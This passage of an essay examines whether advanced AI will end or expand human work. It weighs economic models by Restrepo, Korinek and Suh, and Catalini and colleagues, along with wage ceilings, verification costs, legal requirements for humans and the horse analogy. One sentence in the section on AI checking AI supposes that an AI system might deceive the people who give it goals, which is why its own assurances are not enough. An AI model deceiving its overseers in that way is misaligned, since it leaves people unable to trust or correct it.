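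The case studies may not be typical, though, and nobody knows how many developers there would have been without AI. Job postings look weaker than the total number of developers. Fortune (2026) reports that software postings on Indeed were 14% higher in April 2026 than a year before, and that more than 47% of them mentioned AI. But Indeed Hiring Lab reports that in June they were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, while postings for all jobs had returned to theirs. Pave's *Artificial Intelligence Isn't Killing the Software Engineer (Yet)* (2026), based on payroll data from more than 9,000 companies, also finds that hiring has recovered.

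Young programmers have done worse. Autor and Thompson expect AI to help senior engineers because it takes over their simple tasks, such as writing boilerplate code, and leaves them the design work. For junior engineers, writing working code is the expert task. Under this framework, their pay should therefore fall, but the number of jobs may grow, as with the inventory clerks.

So far, both parts of that prediction have fared poorly. Haldar describes a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 16% relative to the least exposed. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that such losses have mainly taken the form of fewer jobs, with little change in wages. Perhaps companies would rather buy more AI than hire cheaper beginners. Autor and Thompson point out that companies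 can't all hire people who gained their experience somewhere else, and expect apprenticeships or something like medical residencies to provide that experience. That makes sense only if there is still demand for senior engineers when the apprentices finish.

### Would AI be better at the new tasks too?

Radiologists and programmers work with AI that does some tasks well and others badly. A system better than people at every task would also be better at the new ones, however many appeared. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the lesson of radiology is that most jobs are reasonably safe in the medium run, but only as long as AI does not reach AGI.

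The traditional reply to fears about automation doesn't answer this objection. Since 1891, economists have used the phrase "lump of labour" for the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. They are right that human wants have no obvious limit, but people need not be the ones who do the work of meeting them. Autor and colleagues recall Wassily Leontief's comparison with horses, which farms stopped using once they had tractors, although there was still plenty of ploughing to do.

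History is also a weaker guide than it seems, because the census titles come almost entirely from a period when only people could learn a new job by doing it. Until recently, programmers had to spell out every step a machine took, and nobody can do that for skills that people have but can't explain, such as riding a bicycle. New tasks therefore went to people. According to Autor and Thompson, modern AI has arguably overcome this limit because it learns from examples.

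Autor and Thompson offer several replies, although they also take seriously the possibility that human labour loses all its scarcity value. One is that people have always failed to imagine future jobs. Few farmers in 1900 could have foreseen software engineers. Another is that the amount of expertise to master isn't fixed. Both are true, but they preserve human work only if AI remains limited enough that people can do the unimagined jobs, or master the new expertise, better or more cheaply than it can.

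People and AI may work best as a team only for a time. In chess, teams of a person and a computer briefly beat both people and computers playing alone. Then the computers improved until the human partner no longer helped.

Reed's argument about training data suggests a better reply, which is that people might get a head start on any new task because there are no records of it for AI to learn from. This reply also assumes a limit on AI, that it needs many more examples than a person does. How much the head start mattered would depend on whether it lasted months or decades.

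Other arguments for continued human work would hold even if AI were better at everything. Customers may want a person, the law may require one, and somebody has to decide what AI should do and check that it has done it. People might also keep some work because of comparative advantage, the principle that a worker who is worse at everything can still be worth employing while the better workers are busy elsewhere. That depends on computing power and robots being scarce, and it doesn't guarantee a living wage. None of these arguments requires new tasks to appear, so they support the view that human work will continue more than the view that it will multiply.

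Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults in 2030 will work in jobs much like today's, and less certain about 2040 and 2050. People could run short of new work well before AI is better at everything, because the supply depends on how long people keep each new task as well as on how many appear. Suppose 1,000 new tasks appear every year and machines take 30 years to learn each one. People would then have 30,000 of these tasks at any time. If machines needed only two years, people would have 2,000, and the economy would need 15,000 new tasks a year to keep the original number. Many of those tasks would be no use to someone looking for a career, because a person who began three years of training when a task appeared would finish a year after machines had learned it.

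## Work that law, institutions and customers leave to people

New tasks stay with people only while AI is slow to learn them. People may also keep tasks that a machine could already do, for four reasons. Someone has to check the machine's results, the law can require a responsible person, organisations take years to reorganise around a new technology, and some customers want a human. The need for checking and the slowness of reorganisation would probably only delay the end of work. Law and customers' preferences could still keep some tasks for people after superintelligence arrives, but it is less clear how many people would have jobs as a result.

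### Why no laboratory result would end work overnight

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the ICML machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) argues that nothing a company achieves in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Narayanan, who leads a Princeton team that evaluates AI agents, separates four achievements that people tend to treat as one: AI that builds its own successor, AI that thinks like a person, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He thinks none of them guarantees any of the others.

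An AI system that builds its own successor might only try many small changes and keep the ones that work, which older software could already do. Or it might replace the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve AI. Even a system that could replace them would not be enough to cure cancer, because clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years.

Before AI can transform the economy, companies have to connect it to their existing systems, professions such as medicine and law have to make their unwritten knowledge available to it, and governments have to change the rules that prohibit its use. AI also has to become reliable. An agent that is right 70% of the time might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, which a company could then safely hand over. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task, which would make it nearly useless for automation. Narayanan's team found that the accuracy of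 leading models rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

Narayanan includes reliability among the problems no laboratory will solve. That seems wrong, since reliability depends largely on the model, and a better model could be more reliable. His case is stronger for the other problems.

The argument rules out a sudden end of work, but not a gradual one. Narayanan thinks people would remove these barriers in perhaps a couple of decades, even if models stopped improving. Musk's upper estimate for when work becomes optional is about the same.

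They differ on what people would do by then. Narayanan compares workers to a ship's crew. On a rowing boat, the same people pull the oars and choose the direction. When engines took over the rowing, crews came to specialize in navigation and control. He expects AI to take over more and more of the building in the same way, while people decide what to build and evaluate the results.

*AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026) quotes an interview in which Narayanan says AI will do any task that someone can specify precisely, while people will keep what he calls interstitial tasks, the connecting work that has no precise specification. For example, if AI agents handle a cargo's route, insurance and customs forms, and a strike diverts the ship to a port where the importer has no agent, somebody has to notice the problem and decide who is responsible for it. Narayanan thinks people are very unlikely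 to leave such situations to AI, because of "unknown unknowns". *Take the messy job* (Owens, 2026) reports on a book in which three economists make a similar claim, that messiness protects a job from AI better than difficulty does.

Connecting work may not be that safe. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, sees no reason why AI couldn't learn anything people do, including managing other AI systems, if companies paid enough people to let them record their work. Nor is it clear that people will direct the AI. Kaufman (2026), in *Teleoperated Humans*, points out that with satellite navigation, the machine plans the route and the person turns the wheel. Kaufman expects AI to direct people in far more physical work like this.

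Narayanan says his framework holds only until some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, and that human control might become impossible in a distant future. Part of his case is also a proposal that policy should prevent AI from owning and running companies, which he thinks would be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy even if the AI behaved well. If such policy is what keeps people in charge, their jobs depend more on politics than on ability.

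### The cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model around the idea that people will increasingly check what machines produce. For each task, they compare two costs:

cost of automating = difficulty ÷ (computing power × knowledge)

cost of verifying = wage × delay ÷ experience

The cost of verifying work depends on the wage and experience of the expert who checks it, and on how long it takes to find out whether the work was good. That takes milliseconds for a program that won't run and years for an investment. The cost of automating falls quickly because companies keep adding chips and data, but the cost of verifying falls slowly, if at all, because people take years to gain experience.

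A firm uses a machine when automating the task costs less than paying a person. It pays for a check when the check costs less than the most it is willing to spend on one. This produces four kinds of work:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Machines do it and people check it | Machines do it unchecked |
| **Expensive to automate** | People do it and others can check it | People do it and others have to trust them |

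Rearranging the second formula shows that a firm can afford a check when the delay is shorter than budget × experience ÷ wage. If a firm can afford to check only work whose mistakes come to light within ten months, halving its checkers' experience at the same wage would cut that limit to five months.

Catalini and colleagues expect experience to decline because people gain it by doing routine work, which machines are taking over, so fewer beginners become experts. In the simplest version of their model, if routine work falls by half and no other training replaces it, the stock of experience eventually falls by half. Experts also help automate their own jobs, because their corrections and reviews become training data.

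Under this model, pay for any work with measurable results falls towards the cost of computing, however much training the work used to require. People still decide what the machines should do, check the results and take responsibility for them. Coordinators and middle managers disappear, and a firm might shrink to one director with many AI agents.

More machine output needs more checking, which seems to favour the more-work view, but a shortage of checkers doesn't guarantee jobs for them. A firm can skip a check that costs more than it is worth to the firm, and Catalini and colleagues expect unchecked work to spread for this reason. Hiring more experienced checkers may not lower the cost. If an expert with twice the experience checks twice as fast but earns three times as much, each check costs 50% more.

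Firms can also check a sample of the AI's work instead of all of it. Suppose AI raises a company's output from 500 contracts a day to 50,000, and a lawyer can review 50 a day. Reviewing every contract would then take 1,000 lawyers instead of ten, but reviewing one in a hundred would still take ten.

Early evidence from Denmark suggests that workers can check AI's work within their existing hours. Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* quotes a study by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that employers had introduced new tasks, including AI oversight. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out effects larger than 2%.

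Catalini and colleagues also assume part of their model's conclusion. In the model, only human experience can verify results that nobody can measure. If a check becomes measurable, as with an automatic software test, they reclassify it as work for machines. Whatever remains is therefore human by definition, and we can't use that definition to estimate how much will remain.

### Whether AI can check AI

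Firms could avoid the shortage by having AI do the checking. Catalini and colleagues warn that this would create false confidence, because the AI doing the work and the AI checking it may have the same blind spots.

Suppose one system gets one answer in ten wrong, and a second system that checks its answers misses one error in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, one answer in 100 is still wrong after the check. If the systems have identical blind spots, the second misses every error, and one answer in ten is still wrong even though the firm believes it has checked them all.

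Real systems would fall in between. A firm could reduce the overlap by buying the checker from a different developer and having people audit a small sample. People have blind spots too, so to replace a human check, an AI check only has to catch as many errors for less money. Some results are also easy to check. Catalini and colleagues give the examples of mathematical proofs and protein folding, where people can confirm an answer without knowing how the machine found it.

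Superintelligence would make human checking much less useful as quality control. Nobody could usefully review work that would have taken tens of thousands of experts ten years. Where a simple test exists, such as whether a patient recovers, a machine can read the result as well as a person.

People would still have good reason to check whether an AI system was pursuing the goals they gave it, because the system's own assurances aren't enough if it might be deceiving them. This checking could be needed for as long as people want to stay in control, and it becomes more important as AI becomes more capable. But it is specialist work, and even a million specialists would be a tiny part of the world's workforce.

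### A person to hold responsible

Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* contrasts accountants with bookkeeping clerks. Clerks mainly record transactions and reconcile ledgers. An accountant also interprets tax law for a particular client, signs the audit that the bank and the regulator will rely on, and bears the legal risk if the audit is wrong. The US government projects that by 2034 the number of accountants will grow by 5% and the number of clerks will fall by 6%.

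Some laws require a human decision. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed physician or another qualified health professional, rather than software, to decide whether a health insurer can refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. It allows exceptions, for example when the person consents, but the person can then usually demand that a human step in.

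Such rules slow automation. Willison (2026) quotes an essay in which Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most professions are likely to be more protected from it than software engineering, which has very few such rules.

Legislators can rewrite the rules, though, and would face pressure to do so if machines clearly made better decisions than people. Narayanan himself expects regulation to change gradually as people adopt AI.

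A rule that requires a person's signature can also stay in force and employ hardly anyone, because the work it creates depends almost entirely on how long the person has to spend on each decision. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had used software to help reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. At that speed, 300,000 decisions take 100 hours, less than a third of one doctor's working time over two months. At ten minutes each, they would take 50,000 hours and occupy nearly 150 doctors for the same period.

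Kaufman notes that many of the legal and social limits on what AI itself may do don't apply when AI tells people what to do. People then keep their jobs but carry out the AI's decisions.

Taking responsibility for machine work may also require more money than labour. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to sell machine work together with a promise to pay if it goes wrong, and they think the experts who assess these risks may cluster in a few dominant firms. A company with enough capital can pay damages without employing many people. It can't go to prison or lose a medical licence, so laws that rely on such penalties still need a person to punish, though one person could answer for an enormous amount of machine work.

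Laws create far more work when they require somebody to be present the whole time. Many countries set a minimum ratio of adults to children in nurseries, and while such a rule stands, a nursery can't use software to let one adult look after twice as many children. This work is also less exposed to foreign competition. A country that insists on human lawyers may lose contract work to one that doesn't, but young children need care close to home.

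### Rebuilding the organisation

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that how fast society transforms depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. The electrification of factories supports this view. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but American factories did not get most of the benefit of electricity until the 1920s.

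The delay came from the way factories worked. A steam engine turned a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Owners who replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work instead of around the shaft.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning its procedures. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The new procedures are a valuable investment, but the statistics don't count them as output. If the same 100 workers then make 130 units a year with the new procedures, measured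 productivity rises by 44%.

Catalini and colleagues use the J-curve to explain why AI has not yet raised productivity much. They cite an estimate that about 80% of US workers could use language models for at least a tenth of their tasks, but most of these uses need extra software or organisational changes. They think the missing investment is mainly in systems that integrate AI and verify its output.

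Someone has to build those systems, so reorganisation creates work as well as delay. A reader of Narayanan's keynote who works with large companies expects a lot of this work, because automating one task often exposes broken handoffs and unclear responsibilities around it. If AI keeps improving, firms might have to redesign themselves every few years. That would keep people busy for as long as people redesign firms better than AI does.

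New competitors could make the process much shorter than electrification was. A factory owner in 1900 had to convert a building, belts and a workforce, whereas a company that starts with one director and a set of AI agents has nothing to convert. If it sells the same insurance as an established insurer for half the price, customers will switch, and the older company may go out of business before it finishes reorganising. The new company would still need a licence and a bank account, so it couldn't avoid every institutional delay. Electrification's forty years are therefore a poor guide to how long office work would take to change, but they may be a reasonable one for public hospitals and schools, which few competitors can replace.

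### Customers who want a person

In *What will remain for people to do* (2025), the economist Daniel Susskind distinguishes the outcome of a task from the process of doing it. Cashiers and accountants offered personal contact, but many customers mainly wanted to pay for their shopping or file a tax return. Automated checkouts and tax software replaced that contact without imitating it.

People sometimes care how something is done as well as the result. Susskind gives the example of chess. Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, yet by the end of 2022 chess was more popular than at any time since the 1972 world championship, because people enjoy watching other people push their limits. Catalini and colleagues expect similar demand for hand-poured coffee and live theatre, where the human effort that makes them expensive becomes part of the attraction.

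Experiments suggest that the preference can be strong. Xueming Luo and colleagues studied more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company who received sales calls from either a chatbot or a person. Chatbots sold as much as proficient human staff when they did not disclose that they were chatbots, but purchases fell by almost 80% when they disclosed it at the start of the call. The study dates from 2019, when customers had more reason to doubt a machine's competence, and it does not show how much extra they would have paid for a person. Blaine Horton and colleagues reported in 2023 that people valued art less when it was labeled as AI-made, even if they could not distinguish it from human work.

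In both studies, people could not reliably detect the machine for themselves, so the preference protects human workers only if customers know who is doing the work. Companies have an incentive not to tell them. Catalini and colleagues expect a market to develop for proof that a human made or approved a product.

The number of jobs supported by a preference for human workers depends on how many customers each worker can serve. Millions of people can watch the same chess final, so even a very popular game employs few players. But a worker can give personal attention to only a few people at a time. Susskind suggests that a dying person may want another person to feel their suffering with them, not just a machine that recognises it. If everyone wanted and could afford five hours a week of another person's undivided attention, and a full-time job took 35 hours, one person in seven could work full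 time providing it.

Tastes can change, however. Susskind doubts that people will insist on a human no matter how good the alternative becomes. A patient might choose a human doctor over an equally good machine, but not if the doctor missed twice as many cancers. People might even come to prefer art by AI because it draws on more human experience than any one artist could have.

### Which reasons could last

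Superintelligence would eventually remove any reason for employing people that depends on the results they get. Firms have people check AI's work and reorganise around it to get better or cheaper results. If machines could do this as well, people might keep the work for a few years in a new software company and a few decades in a health service.

A law that reserves work for people can rest on a practical reason or a moral one. If a country requires a human doctor because doctors make fewer mistakes than software, the rule loses its justification once that stops being true. A country might also require a human judge because its citizens believe that only a person should sentence another person to prison. Susskind thinks a purely moral objection could survive any improvement in machines, although the improvements would test how firmly people held it. There are few judges, but voters could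 apply the same belief to teaching and care work, which employ far more people.

The wish for human company is probably the most durable reason for leaving work to people, because no improvement can turn a machine into a person. That wish could keep many people employed, but mostly in care, teaching, hospitality and performance rather than in carrying out the many ideas that Huang expects to keep them busy.

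## Wages and jobs if machines can do every task

If machines could do every task that people can, including surgery, plumbing and comforting the sick, people could still have jobs, because machines would be limited in number and would cost money to run. But employers would not pay a worker more than a machine costs for the same work, and production would depend less and less on people as the number of machines grew.

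*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) analyzes this case under two assumptions. The first is that some finite amount of computing power can do any kind of work as well as a person can. The second is that the world's supply of computing power keeps growing without limit. Restrepo calls the first assumption AGI, but it includes physical work, so it amounts to full automation.

The assumption that machines can do every task includes social work too. Restrepo asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if they could have a tireless system that knew them perfectly and was available at any hour. Such a system might be extremely expensive, but the model only requires that some amount of computing power would be enough to do the work.

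### Which work machines would take over

A machine that can do a job may still have something better to do, since computing power that goes to one task isn't available for another. To work out where it would go, Restrepo divides work into two kinds:

- **Bottleneck work** has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. If the amount stays fixed, its price rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, feeding people and maintaining infrastructure.
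- **Supplementary work** can stay at a fixed amount while the economy grows, and its price stays within bounds. Restrepo's tentative examples include crafts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics.

Machines eventually take over all the bottleneck work. If people repaired all the trucks and machines did everything else, the value of an hour of repair work would rise as the economy grew, until it exceeded any fixed cost of using a machine. Trucking companies would switch to machines later if a machine cost $10,000 an hour than if it cost $100, but they would still switch. Mechanics could still work alongside the machines, but their labor would no longer limit economic growth.

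Live music might go differently. Suppose robots that can satisfy an audience as a string quartet cost $100 an hour each, and human players earn $40. If concert prices never rise enough to push players' pay above $100, nobody has a reason to build the robots, however rich the economy becomes.

*A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents this as a finding that most human work would survive. Restrepo says only that much of today's work may never be automated, and calls this an "intriguing possibility". The model doesn't determine how much work is supplementary, and if none is, machines end up doing some of the work in every job.

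### The ceiling on wages

If one machine does the work of one worker and rents for $2 an hour, the wage can't stay above $2. An employer who pays $5 will lose business to a competitor who rents the machine and saves $3 an hour. If machines become scarce and the rent rises to $100, the wage can rise as high as $100.

The rent on a machine depends on what else it could be doing. When there are only a few machines and workers earn $30 an hour, employers will bid the rent up to about $30. The rent could go higher if a machine could earn $100 an hour designing drugs, and it will fall as manufacturers build more machines. In Restrepo's model, people still earn something after full automation because hiring a person frees a machine for other work.

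The wage ceiling also varies by job. If it takes a tenth of a machine to replace a programmer and ten machines to replace a plumber, then at a rent of $2 per machine the ceiling is 20 cents for programmers and $20 for plumbers, so someone who can do both jobs would be better off as a plumber.

Pay equals the ceiling in work that people share with machines and is lower in work that only people do, as with the quartet players, who earn $40. Machines aren't used for that work because enough people will do it for less than a machine would cost. Supplementary jobs may therefore be secure, but in this model their pay can't rise indefinitely.

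### Why the labour share shrinks

Once machines do some of every kind of work, people and machines simply add to each other's output. In that case Restrepo's equation for total output (Y) is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the supply of computing power, H is the amount it would take to replace every worker, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. Workers receive H/(Q + H) of all income. H depends on how many people there are and what they can do, so as Q grows, their share falls towards zero.

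For example, suppose there are 100 workers, and each worker or machine produces $2 of output an hour:

| Machines | Output per hour | Wage per hour | Labour share | Output lost if half the workers stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $400 | $2 | 50% | 25% |
| 900 | $2,000 | $2 | 10% | 5% |
| 9,900 | $20,000 | $2 | 1% | 0.5% |

Nobody's pay falls in this table. Under partial automation, wages have risen even as labour's share of income fell. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) attribute 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share.

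The share would take a long time to reach zero. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about the paper, Benzell and Fradkin ask where it would be 100 years after AGI. Benzell puts the chance that it will have fallen far below today's 60%, perhaps to between 5% and 20%, at more than 90%, but the chance that it will be below 1% at less than 10%.

The labour share might never reach zero if customers keep insisting on people for some services. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) give the example of professional sport in *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's paper. If people always spent 5% of their income on such services, then with 9,900 machines the 100 workers would share about $1,000 an hour, or $10 each, and their pay would grow as fast as the economy. But if spending on these services stopped growing because people wanted only a certain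 number of matches and concerts, however rich they were, the labour share would still shrink towards zero.

### A guarantee with a weak starting point

Restrepo also argues that full automation can't make workers as a group worse off than they would be without the machines. Suppose one worker in 100 moved to a zone without AI and produced what people produced before AI existed. In a competitive economy, this move could not raise total output, because somebody would already have profited from making it. So these workers must add at least as much to output where they are now, and employers in a competitive economy pay them what they add.

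If workers earned $30 an hour before the machines arrived, the average wage therefore can't fall to $2, whatever happens in particular occupations. The guarantee depends on people having access to the land, energy and materials that the zone would need. It also compares full automation with an economy that has no such machines. Thompson and colleagues point out that people already work in a partly automated economy, and are much less certain that going from there to full automation would benefit them.

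### Why wages could rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that wages could collapse before machines can do every task. Their model starts from a partly automated economy and ranks tasks by complexity, with machines becoming able to do increasingly complex ones. In the baseline AGI scenario, full automation takes 20 years, and wages rise slightly before they collapse. In a faster scenario, full automation takes five years, and wages collapse after about three.

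A simple example shows why wages fall before machines can do every task. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, 900 machines and 1,000 equally important tasks. When machines can do 800 of the tasks, the 100 workers have to cover the other 200, so they are scarce and well paid. When machines can do 950, only 50 tasks need people. If one worker does each of those, the other 50 workers have to do the same work as machines, at the machines' rate. Those workers would compete for any better-paid job in the 50 human tasks, which brings everyone's wage down to the rent of a machine.

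With 9,900 machines instead of 900, workers would stay scarce until machines could do 99% of the tasks. Wages therefore depend on whether the number of machines keeps up with the share of tasks they can do, and collapse if it falls far enough behind.

With the values that Korinek and Suh use, wages end up about 64% below where they started, so somebody who earns $30 an hour today would earn about $11. Output, meanwhile, grows by 18% a year.

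This is consistent with Restrepo's guarantee. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, the wage after full automation is the same as it would be if machines could do nothing. Workers earn more than that today because machines already do 61% of the tasks in the model, which lets people concentrate on the rest. Full automation removes this advantage, so workers' pay can fall by nearly two-thirds without leaving them worse off than in an economy without machines.

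The models also differ in what holds automation back. Korinek and Suh let the list of automatable tasks grow on a fixed schedule, whether or not there are enough machines to do them. Restrepo considers two extremes. If computing power is scarce, firms automate a task only when they have enough computing power to make it worthwhile, and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, they use each breakthrough at once, and a group of workers takes a sudden pay cut when machines become able to do the last of its tasks, much as in Korinek and Suh's collapse.

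There is evidence for both extremes. Thompson and colleagues note that microprocessor performance per dollar grew 48% a year in the decade to 2004 but only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. They also cite a study of jobs that computer vision could already do, which found that people would often remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. But Genewein and colleagues estimated a fourfold yearly fall in AI costs. At that rate, a task that costs 1,000 times as much to do with AI as with a worker today would cost about the same either way in five years. That makes a sudden fall in pay more plausible for office work than for jobs that need a robot.

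Both models are more favourable to workers when machines also do research, although labour's share of income keeps falling. In Restrepo's model, better technology raises the output of every machine and every worker. If computing power grew by 20% a year and technology improved by 10%, wages would rise by 10% a year and output by about 30%. Korinek and Suh likewise find that wages can recover after a collapse if automated research speeds up technology enough.

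Korinek and Suh also consider protecting wages by reserving jobs such as priest, judge or lawmaker for people. With enough of these "nostalgic jobs", labour would stay scarce and wages could keep growing. But when they simulate a government that slows automation to maximise wage growth, the economy eventually produces only a tiny fraction of what it could have.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

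People have a comparative advantage in the tasks where they lag machines the least. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, thinks most people could have well-paid work even if AI becomes better than them at everything. He uses the textbook example of an investor who types faster than his secretary but still employs one because the investor's time is worth more when spent making deals.

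Suppose an investor earns $1,000 an hour from deals and could type a batch of letters in half an hour. A secretary needs an hour and charges $30. Typing the letters himself would cost the investor $500 in lost deals, so both gain if he hires the secretary.

The secretary's wage depends on the investor's time being limited. Suppose the investor could rent a machine that types as fast as he does, finishing in half an hour the letters that take the secretary an hour. If the machine rented for $2 an hour, the letters would cost him $1, so he would pay the secretary at most $1 for an hour's work. If it rented for $100 an hour, he would pay up to $50. The most the secretary can charge therefore depends on the machine's rent, even though typing is the task at which the secretary is least inferior in both cases.

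Comparative advantage shows that some division of work benefits both sides as long as machines are scarce, but not that the pay is enough to live on. Barnett (2025) observes in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that one can always create a job for somebody who will accept an arbitrarily low wage. Korinek says in a lecture on the economics of advanced AI that if people are willing to work at any wage, a fall in the demand for labour eventually lowers wages but hardly changes the number of jobs.

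The principle also doesn't imply that any occupation would be left to people alone. When a very large country trades with a small one, the large country may produce both goods and set their prices. In Restrepo's model, machines would be like the large country. Even if truck repair were the job where people fell least short of machines, there would be too few people to repair all the trucks in a growing economy, so machines would do repairs too.

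Employers might not hire people for some jobs even at a wage of zero. Andrey Fradkin, Benzell's co-host, doubts that a person could contribute anything to a fully automated chip factory. A plant designed only for robots might have no lighting or walkways, and letting a person in could cost more than their work was worth.

### Workers and horses

The economist Wassily Leontief's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983) compares workers with horses. This comparison is a good test of the principle of comparative advantage, because horses had a comparative advantage too.

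Tractors eventually replaced most horses on American farms, but for decades it looked as if the two would share the work. A tractor sales booklet from 1915, quoted in *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, said that "some horses will always have to be kept" for light jobs. As late as 1940, most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor, and only 5% had a tractor and no horses or mules. But tractors kept improving. By 1960, only three million horses remained in the United States, according to Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Labor in the Second Machine Age*.

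Productivity statistics would not have shown that tractors were making horses unnecessary. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, divided a constant harvest by the falling number of horses and found that output per horse rose steadily. If a farm harvests 1,000 tonnes with 100 horses and later the same amount with ten horses and some tractors, output per horse has risen tenfold, but the ten horses are no better at ploughing. Output per worker could rise in the same way just before people became unnecessary.

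Horses disappeared from farms because their remaining work was worth less than their upkeep. In a passage that Fabius Maximus (2015) reprinted, Leontief wrote that lower wages could postpone the replacement of workers, much as smaller rations of oats could have postponed the replacement of horses. Such cuts could not go on for long, because workers and horses both have to eat.

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives three reasons why people might do better:

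- Engines were better than horses by a similar margin at everything, but AI's lead over people varies by task. One AI might be worth 1,000 software engineers but only two economists.
- People can use new technology to become more productive, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor.
- People own the machines and will spend some of the proceeds on things that other people make.

AI's uneven lead over people helps them choose the right work, but it doesn't remove the ceiling on their wages. If the AI in Tabarrok's example rents for $2 an hour, an economist can earn at most $1 an hour and an engineer a fifth of a cent. The argument that technology raises wages is also weaker under full automation. Tractors raised farmers' pay because somebody had to drive them, but a machine that can do every task can also drive a tractor.

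Spending on human-made things is the strongest of the three because it could create demand for human work that machines can't meet. But it depends on tastes and on who owns the machines. Tabarrok himself describes a bad outcome in which fairly expensive robots of human-level intelligence replace many workers without adding much to growth.

People still keep horses for pleasure, but far fewer than when horses pulled ploughs. *On comparative advantage and AGI* uses this decline to argue that nothing in economics guarantees a job for everyone who wants one. The comparison shows that a worker can be useful and still produce less than it costs to support them. It doesn't show that this will happen to people, because the cost of living could fall along with wages. Korinek notes that the effect on workers depends on how fast wages fall compared with the prices of what workers buy. He expects wages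 to fall faster than the price of energy, which would be serious because producing food takes a lot of energy.

### When machines need the same land

Machines need electricity, metals and land. If the supply of these is limited, machines compete with people for resources as well as for jobs, and Restrepo's zone without AI may be impossible to set up. Benzell compares the zone to a forest where anyone can cut wood to make a living, but a very capable AI might already have used the wood.

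Barnett builds this into a standard equation for output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

Here A is the level of technology, L is labour (including machines that replace workers), K is other equipment, W is land, and the exponents a, b and c add up to 1. Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If labour and equipment both grow 1,000-fold on the same land, wages fall by half. If labour grows 1,000-fold and equipment doesn't grow at all, wages fall by 94%.

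With these numbers, a shortage of equipment would hurt wages much more than a shortage of land. Barnett thinks an equipment shortage could happen fairly soon, because the world can add computer chips much faster than railways. Land matters more in the long run, since people can build more railways but can create hardly any more land. Doubling A would cancel out the halving of wages, and Barnett accepts that technology could improve fast enough to keep wages from falling for many years. But it can't improve forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

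Before the Industrial Revolution, when wages fell below what people needed to survive, workers died, labour became scarcer, and wages rose again. Machines that can do every job remove this floor on wages, because they keep working at any wage that covers their running costs. Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

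Benzell is much more optimistic and gives a chance of about 70% that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today. Neither figure comes from a calculation. The gap between them indicates how little anyone can conclude about wages from the models without knowing how scarce land and energy will be.

Scarce land wouldn't make people as a whole poorer. In Barnett's equation, the 1,000-fold expansion that halves wages raises the income from land about 500-fold. Restrepo also notes in a footnote that wages and the returns to land together would rise even without the income from computing power. Landowners would do much better than people who had only their labour to sell.

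### Jobs that production does not need

Machines that can do every task won't threaten most jobs while they are scarce. Restrepo estimates the world's computing power at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. By those estimates, eight billion brains have 80,000 to 8 million times the capacity of all the world's computers. If replacing a person took as much computing power as a brain has, the world's supply would have to double 16 to 23 times to match the human population. Even at one doubling a year, that would take about two decades.

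Even if machines could do every task, people would therefore go on doing most of the work until there were enough machines, and the ceiling on pay would stay high while machines were scarce. This contradicts the end-of-work view, which requires full automation to make human labour unnecessary straight away. But it doesn't support the more-work view either, because people in these models don't gain any work and only keep some of what they had for a while, as the machines are being used for other tasks.

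Later, when machines far outnumber people, people could still have jobs, but production would barely depend on their work. A café could still employ a waiter whom the customers like, at a wage that suits both sides. Restrepo observes that if half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse, but that after full automation "we would not be missed". In the example with 9,900 machines, output would fall by only 0.5% if half the workers left.

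## Whether people who need not work would be idle

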